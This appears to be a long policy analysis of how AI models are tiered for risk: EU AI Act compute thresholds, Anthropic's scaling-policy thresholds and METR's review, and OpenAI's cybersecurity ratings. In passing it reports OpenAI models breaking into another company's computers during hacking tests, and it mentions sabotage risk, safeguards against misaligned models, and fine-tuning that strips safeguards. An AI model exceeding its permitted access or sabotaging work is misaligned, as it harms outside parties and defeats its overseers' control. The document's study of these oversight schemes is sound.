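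The calculation is easy to get wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small part of them at a time. Putting the total into the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is six times the threshold, while the correct figure, based on the active parameters, is a third of the threshold. The European Commission's version of the formula defines N as the total number of parameters, but it applies only to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A provider who overlooked that condition would put DeepSeek-V3 in the wrong tier.

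Providers may instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with a billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours. At half of the chips' top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

Either way, an estimate may be off by up to 30%. A provider could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the line. Models in this range are boundary cases even before anyone asks what they can do. The total also depends on what the provider includes:

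| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into its own | Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate |

Outsiders cannot easily check the result. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, like the US and UK, relies on companies' self-reported figures and has no independent technical means of verifying them.

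### Capable models below the line

There appears to be no reliable public count of the models above the threshold, and no published compute figures for the current models closest to it. Some of the small models among the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the formula, a model trained on that much data could use up to 46 billion parameters per token, more than DeepSeek-V3 uses, and stay below 10²⁵ operations if later training added little.

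Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of small models. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed to average 35% across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on such benchmarks. The models in the sample, which include Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, are also old now.

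A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if developers train it on much more data. The European Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train and one with 3.8 billion that took only 7.5 × 10²². Puri's figures therefore show that capable models have become easier to run, but not how quickly the compute needed to train one has fallen.

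Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, is a clearer gap. Suppose a company uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 42 trillion tokens. Another company uses this model to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a dense 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which count if the text is private, and the training takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The total is 5.8 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold, even though the small model was trained on the output of one that took about five times the threshold to train.

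The gap may be narrower for a company that distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. It has not explained how this fits with excluding the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total.

The threshold does not count computation used when a model is running. A developer can get better results without further training by letting a model reason for longer, try a problem many times or use tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they describe a change that could happen after classification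 and that a training threshold would miss. A customer could make the change without the provider knowing.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the threshold may overlook small systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and catch models that used a lot of compute but play little part in society. It also questions why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. This is largely a criticism of the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so that even a perfect measure of capability would miss a mediocre model that half the banks in Europe relied on.

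### Harms that need very little compute

Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, also estimated how much computing power criminals and propagandists would need to run harmful campaigns with small models. The study covers disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based each campaign on a historical case, such as automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum, and broke it down into the texts, images and recordings it would require. Measurements on an older data-centre chip showed how much computation each item took. Puri then varied details such as message length and image resolution to get a range for each campaign.

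Most of these ranges fell within what that one chip or a high-end Apple desktop could handle. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have covered even the upper estimates for every campaign.

The study assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job, which Puri says is not fully proven. As partial support, Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models.

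"Low-compute" in this study refers to the size of a model and the hardware needed to run it, so the results do not show that the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations misclassifies any particular model. By the formula, though, a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so most models of this size are probably below it.

Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy. Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls takes more computing power than any of the campaigns. That comparison concerns limits on running models, but a training threshold has a similar problem. A threshold low enough to cover every model that can write a convincing phishing email would also cover very many harmless ones. Fraud laws and security measures at banks and email providers seem better suited to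 these harms than a tier meant for the most advanced models.

### Should a biology model be in the top tier?

The hardest case for the threshold may be a specialised model that is dangerous in one field and useless in most others. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. The models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the company filters requests to the larger ones for safety.

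Qureshi and colleagues assess the danger using a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from intending an attack to releasing a pathogen. They think ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing, building and weaponizing a pathogen, and learning from tests. Making several steps easier can raise an attacker's chance of success even if no single step becomes trivial.

This evidence is fairly weak. Qureshi and colleagues worked from ESM3's documentation, ran no experiments and describe their ratings as subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. The evidence better supports examining ESM3 more closely than concluding that it has already made an attack much easier.

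The compute figure is also doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 771 billion tokens. The formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ for one pass through that data, so the developers would have needed 165 passes to reach the stated figure. The figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which would have needed only two or three.

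The mistake matters because the Commission uses a lower compute threshold, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest ESM3 is well above it. If the figure belongs to the largest version, the downloadable version, which worries them most, is probably far below the threshold.

Besides compute, the Commission's test looks at whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. The Act's definition is broader, requiring "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as meeting that standard. ESM3 has enough parameters and performs several tasks, including predicting a protein's structure and suggesting its function.

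Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the European Commission's guidelines offer no clear way to classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Their paper does not discuss an exception in the guidelines, under which a model that fails the compute and language test can still qualify if it is exceptionally general. The guidelines are also not binding. However, the Commission's examples of models that are too narrow include those built only for chess, weather or physical systems, even when trained with 10²⁴ operations. ESM3 performs several tasks, but they all concern proteins, so it looks more like these models than like a chatbot.

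The best textual argument for including ESM3 is that the Act's criteria for designating models list "biological sequences" as a type of input or output. That mention would be odd if no biology model could ever qualify. But the phrase could refer to a general model that handles biological sequences along with ordinary text.

ESM3 is probably not a general-purpose model under the Commission's current reading, so the Commission could not designate it as a systemic-risk model without changing that reading. Lowering the 10²⁵ threshold would not help, because only general-purpose models can enter the systemic-risk tier. The Act also excludes models developed and released solely for scientific research, which could prevent the designation of some versions. If ESM3 is as dangerous as Qureshi and colleagues fear, its classification is too low for the Act's purpose, even though it follows the Act's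 criteria.

They suggest that the Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly, revise its guidelines, or ask legislators to let it designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls. Revising the guidelines would be simplest, although a broader test might also cover many harmless scientific models. An amendment aimed at dangerous specialist models would be more precise but much slower.

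### More models above a fixed line

The threshold also produces errors in the other direction. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models and that reaching the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

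Frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months, according to figures Ansari cites. If that pace held from late 2023 to late 2026, frontier compute grew 64-fold while the threshold did not change. Many models now above the threshold may be far from the most advanced, which would make them false highs by the Act's own definition.

France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it regularly. The regular review matters more than the new number, because if the compute used to train frontier models keeps doubling every six months, a tenfold increase makes up for only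 about 20 months of growth.

Limited staffing is another reason to raise the compute threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. If dozens of models need its attention, it may have too little time for the few most dangerous ones.

There are good reasons to keep the threshold where it is. A model does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. One that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so later, when more people may have access to it. Better training methods also produce more capability from 10²⁵ operations than was possible in 2023, so a new model just above the threshold may be more capable than the models the legislators had in mind.

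Wrongly placing a model in the higher tier is easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out, because the provider can submit evidence and ask for the model to be removed. If the Commission raised the threshold too far, it would have to find the dangerous models that had dropped out and designate them itself. A higher threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission had already shown that it can do this.

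### The routes for correcting a classification

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The top-tier duties then apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case, the duties apply once the Commission notifies the provider, which can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

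For the second kind of designation, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The list begins with parameters, data and training compute (Better Regulation, *Annex XIII*, 2024). The rest of the annex, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds the model's inputs and outputs, benchmark results, autonomy and tools, and numbers of business and other users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

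These criteria cover much of what the compute threshold misses. The Commission could consider tools that make a model more capable in use, or how many companies depend on it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so the Commission need not show that a model meets every criterion. However, it can apply the criteria only after someone has noticed the model.

A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. The Commission has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025 but appointed the panel only in June 2026, so for about ten months there was no panel to send alerts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November 2026. It had already contributed questions to the Commission's inquiries into recent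 incidents with AI agents and was still working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations and specific risks.

The Commission can also reclassify whole groups of models by adopting a delegated act, as it can with the high-risk list. It can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold, add other benchmarks and indicators, or update Annex XIII. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year but the systemic-risk criteria as an item to "de-prioritise". If the Commission follows these priorities, it may raise the threshold before it has better criteria for finding dangerous models below it.

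By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a designation, a qualified alert or a delegated act changing the threshold. Its account of the November meeting mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions but none of these measures, and Ansari listed the 10²⁵ threshold as still in force in September. Some of these measures may have been taken without being made public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. A complete list would make it much easier for outsiders to spot missing models.

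When one company modifies another's general-purpose model, the European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission considers the change significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

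The larger of these limits, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, is roughly the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's entire main training run. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the one-third mark and calls the rule forward-looking. Small modifications can still matter because, as Ansari notes, fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Under the one-third guide, a company that removed them with little compute would usually not become the model's provider.

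The Commission counts all the compute used over a model's life, so further training by the original provider can push a model over the threshold after its release. However, a provider that put the model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission treats all later versions from the same pre-training run as one model, a much more capable release with a new name may still benefit from this delay.

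## Anthropic's safety levels and the difficulty of ruling a capability out

Some AI developers run their own tier schemes, and they can test a trained model for dangerous abilities instead of inferring them from training compute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its scheme, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic writes the criteria, assesses its own models against them and can change the rules. It therefore has more control over its tiers than any provider has under the AI Act.

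The policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with a science degree make a biological weapon. Until 2026, a model that reached a threshold needed a stronger set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from opportunistic thieves. It designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for weapons-related material.

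According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge. Version 3.0, which took effect that month, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Crossing a threshold now has fewer automatic consequences than it did in 2023.

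### What a rule-out test can establish

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone build a weapon by letting them try, so testers use easier tasks. If a model cannot answer basic questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, it probably cannot guide a beginner through the whole process, so the testers can rule the capability out. If the model answers well, they learn much less, because a real attacker would also need materials, practical skill and luck. Good answers mean the testers can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous.

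A poor test result supports a lower tier only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. In a review of the policy's first year, still available on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, but a determined user would try both techniques.

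Models also keep improving between tests, so a rule-out needs a margin. The first policy measured this margin in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic was supposed to show that a model would remain below the threshold even after a sixfold increase, and to test again after a fourfold increase or three months of other improvements, so that the retest came before the margin ran out. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three months to six. It explained that the science of evaluation could not support so precise a margin and that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. Its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin.

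How long a margin lasts depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. Over six months that is a threefold increase, well inside the old margin. At twice that rate, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, which exceeds the margin. A fixed interval between assessments therefore gives less protection when AI progress speeds up.

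Version 3.4 has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report covers its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These triggers should catch large jumps if Anthropic recognises them as large.

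Google DeepMind builds the margin into the alert threshold. Its Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and sets the threshold for early-warning evaluations below them. This is meant to give the company time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. The company must accept some false alarms and decide in advance which score counts as a warning. Anthropic moved away from prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too conservative. The change gave it flexibility but made it harder for outsiders to tell whether a borderline result should have changed the tier.

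### Claude Opus 4 and the biology threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed a release under ASL-2 only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model could therefore need ASL-3 either because it had reached a threshold or because Anthropic had not shown that it was well below one. Anthropic gave the second reason for Opus 4, saying it had not yet determined whether the model required ASL-3 but could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models.

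Preparation made this decision easier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on the safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic had also made the level easier to meet. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic changed the tier's requirements days before first using it.

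The best public evidence on whether models of that generation could help amateurs in a laboratory came nine months later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. It found no significant difference between those who had help from mid-2025 AI models and those who did not in how many completed a core set of biology tasks.

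The design was strong. Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, fixed their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group, and had independent adjudicators judge the results. They describe it as the largest public trial of its kind. It also filled a gap left by written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Models were already outperforming experts on those tests, but the tests do not measure manual skill or whether a beginner can get expert answers out of a model and use them.

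A trial of this size can miss a large effect, so a null result would not establish that the models gave novices no real help and that ASL-3 was a false high. Suppose that the two groups were equal in size and that 10% of unaided novices finished the tasks. If AI help doubled the rate to 20%, an increase that would worry most biosecurity officials, a trial with 153 people would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, AI help would have to raise the rate to about 27%.

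The trial and the threshold also differ somewhat in scope. Anthropic's threshold covers groups as well as individuals, and it includes people with basic technical training, who may get more from a model than the average novice. Building a weapon also takes planning and materials, and a model might help with those even if it can't improve anyone's laboratory technique. But an attacker cannot skip the laboratory work, so evidence that AI gives little help with it should lower the estimate of the overall danger.

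Opus 4 was not a false high under the policy's criteria, which assigned ASL-3 to models whose danger Anthropic could not rule out. It may still have been one given the scheme's purpose, and the trial makes that more likely but does not settle it. Waiting for the trial's results would have left a new model under weaker safeguards for most of a year, and Anthropic would have released better models in that time.

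### The biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns existing kinds of weapon and people with basic technical backgrounds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached this lower threshold. Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards as a precaution for Opus 4, so they were in place when the case for them became stronger.

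*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. The company revised its past rating of the risk from existing kinds of weapon upward, though no higher than "low". A model can be in the right tier and still lack some of the protection that tier requires.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026. A model now reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden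 jump in capability in advance.

The higher threshold is harder to test than the lower one. A trial can recruit 153 novices, but there are only a few hundred specialists of the relevant kind, and much of what they know may never have been written down. The consequences of crossing the higher threshold are modest. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers. It recommends that the industry go further, with security that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to defeat.

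### AI that speeds up AI research

Another threshold concerns models that accelerate the development of better models. Such models could bring all the other dangers sooner, and safeguards planned for next year might be needed within months. Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not but said that the assessment relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. As a precaution, the company published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

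Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

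Doubling the rate of progress would require algorithmic progress to more than double if compute growth stayed the same. In the policy's example, a ninefold yearly gain comes from three times as much training compute and threefold better algorithms. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. With compute still growing only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

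Anthropic revised the definition twice in the months before having to apply it. In April 2026 it specified that the doubling meant progress in AI capabilities, since readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible aim, but both changes excluded situations that someone might have counted under the earlier wording.

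In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, broad questions and framing.

The August report led to a closer examination. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, and the dates run as follows:

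| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic's revised definition takes effect |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models covered by the August report |
| 12 August | METR begins its work at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 29 October | METR finishes its work at Anthropic |
| 2 November | Anthropic warns investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
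| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of the acceleration and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

### What METR found

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

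*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

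METR's broader assessment covered the situation in October. Over eleven weeks, a small team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not try the unreleased models. Its main public measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

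That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger.

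Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. How far the gains extend to open-ended work is unclear.

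Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem the threshold exists to address. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment much more than was ideal.

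*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further than the assessment team did, arguing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She reasons that since compute growth has not sped up, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, their work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

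In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. This closely matches Cotra's result, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra also assumed that progress had doubled and calculated what that would imply about researchers' work, so the result cannot confirm that progress has doubled.

### Was the August position a false low?

If the threshold depended only on observed progress, the July models would be a boundary case, because the estimate of 1.97 is too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below two. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Anthropic also thought that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, although AI had helped to sustain it.

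The policy also counts expected progress, which makes the August position look weaker. A company that measures an acceleration of 1.97 and is about to give its researchers better models has good reason to expect it to reach two. Anthropic reasoned this way in November. In the passage Zinner quotes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

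Anthropic's explanation for acting on expectations is sound, because much of the evidence consists of "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. But this was also true in August. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders cannot tell whether its forecast changed in the autumn or it began to give an existing forecast more weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to estimates that rose in the meantime, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a later one and 1.9 in METR's analysis. This gives some support to the view that the evidence got stronger.

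The August position was probably a false low under the "expect" part of the test, though a close one, and Anthropic corrected it in 88 days. The public wording is harder to defend, because Anthropic said it had not passed a factor of two while privately thinking it might have.

The August decision looks even less cautious when compared with the treatment of Opus 4. In 2025, Anthropic had to apply the higher level unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold. Under that rule, an estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of two would clearly have triggered the higher level. Version 3.4 reverses the default by treating the research threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The same uncertainty could therefore put a model in the higher tier in 2025 and the lower one in 2026.

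A low classification also reduces outside scrutiny. The policy requires a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed the research threshold. By deciding that its models were below that threshold, Anthropic avoided a compulsory check on the decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR was able to challenge the classification because Anthropic chose to give it access.

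The November determination may not close this gap. The review rule applies to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's determination was about its overall pace of progress. A day earlier, the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The policy does set out what Anthropic plans to do at this point, including keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development work and attempting ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. On 10 November the company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

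## OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI also assigns its own models a separate tier for each kind of danger it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each category, a model can reach a High or a Critical threshold. OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first Critical one in September. Between the two ratings, its models broke into another company's computers while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack.

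### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the thresholds. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Without human help, exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal |
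| During development | Security controls, such as isolated workloads and constant monitoring of logs | Safeguards against misuse and against harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate standards |
| Large-scale internal use | Safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions | The same safeguards as during development |
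| Before release | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which reviews the test results and recommends a rating and safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

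OpenAI must assess every frontier model it plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially improve on earlier ones. It tests versions of a model that rarely refuse dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might find a way past the refusals. Testers therefore have to remove some safeguards to learn which ones the model needs. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better tools may later get more out of the same model.

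### The ratings from February to November 2026

| Model | Date | Cybersecurity rating | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | High | A precaution, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and other models before Astra | Before August | High | OpenAI's assessments put them at High, not Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Preliminary internal tests and expert assessments |
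| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September | Critical | The model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Critical | Further tests against the Critical threshold |

The first High rating led to a public dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Such a release would have broken a new California law that requires AI developers to follow their published safety policies. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a High model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

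The framework lists these safeguards for large-scale internal use without any condition about autonomy. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, does mention dangers that arise "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The watchdog's reading of the requirement was better, but OpenAI's had some basis in the original text.

In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that outside testers could not verify whether a model was safe to release and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to them. It accepted that the company's updated safeguards for GPT-5.5 might well be robust.

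OpenAI raised Astra's cybersecurity tier in two steps. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. The first step resembled Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic could not rule out a higher risk level for biological weapons.

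The Critical rating disrupted development less than the framework had suggested. OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still describes the update as future work. By then OpenAI had paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, but other work on the model continued.

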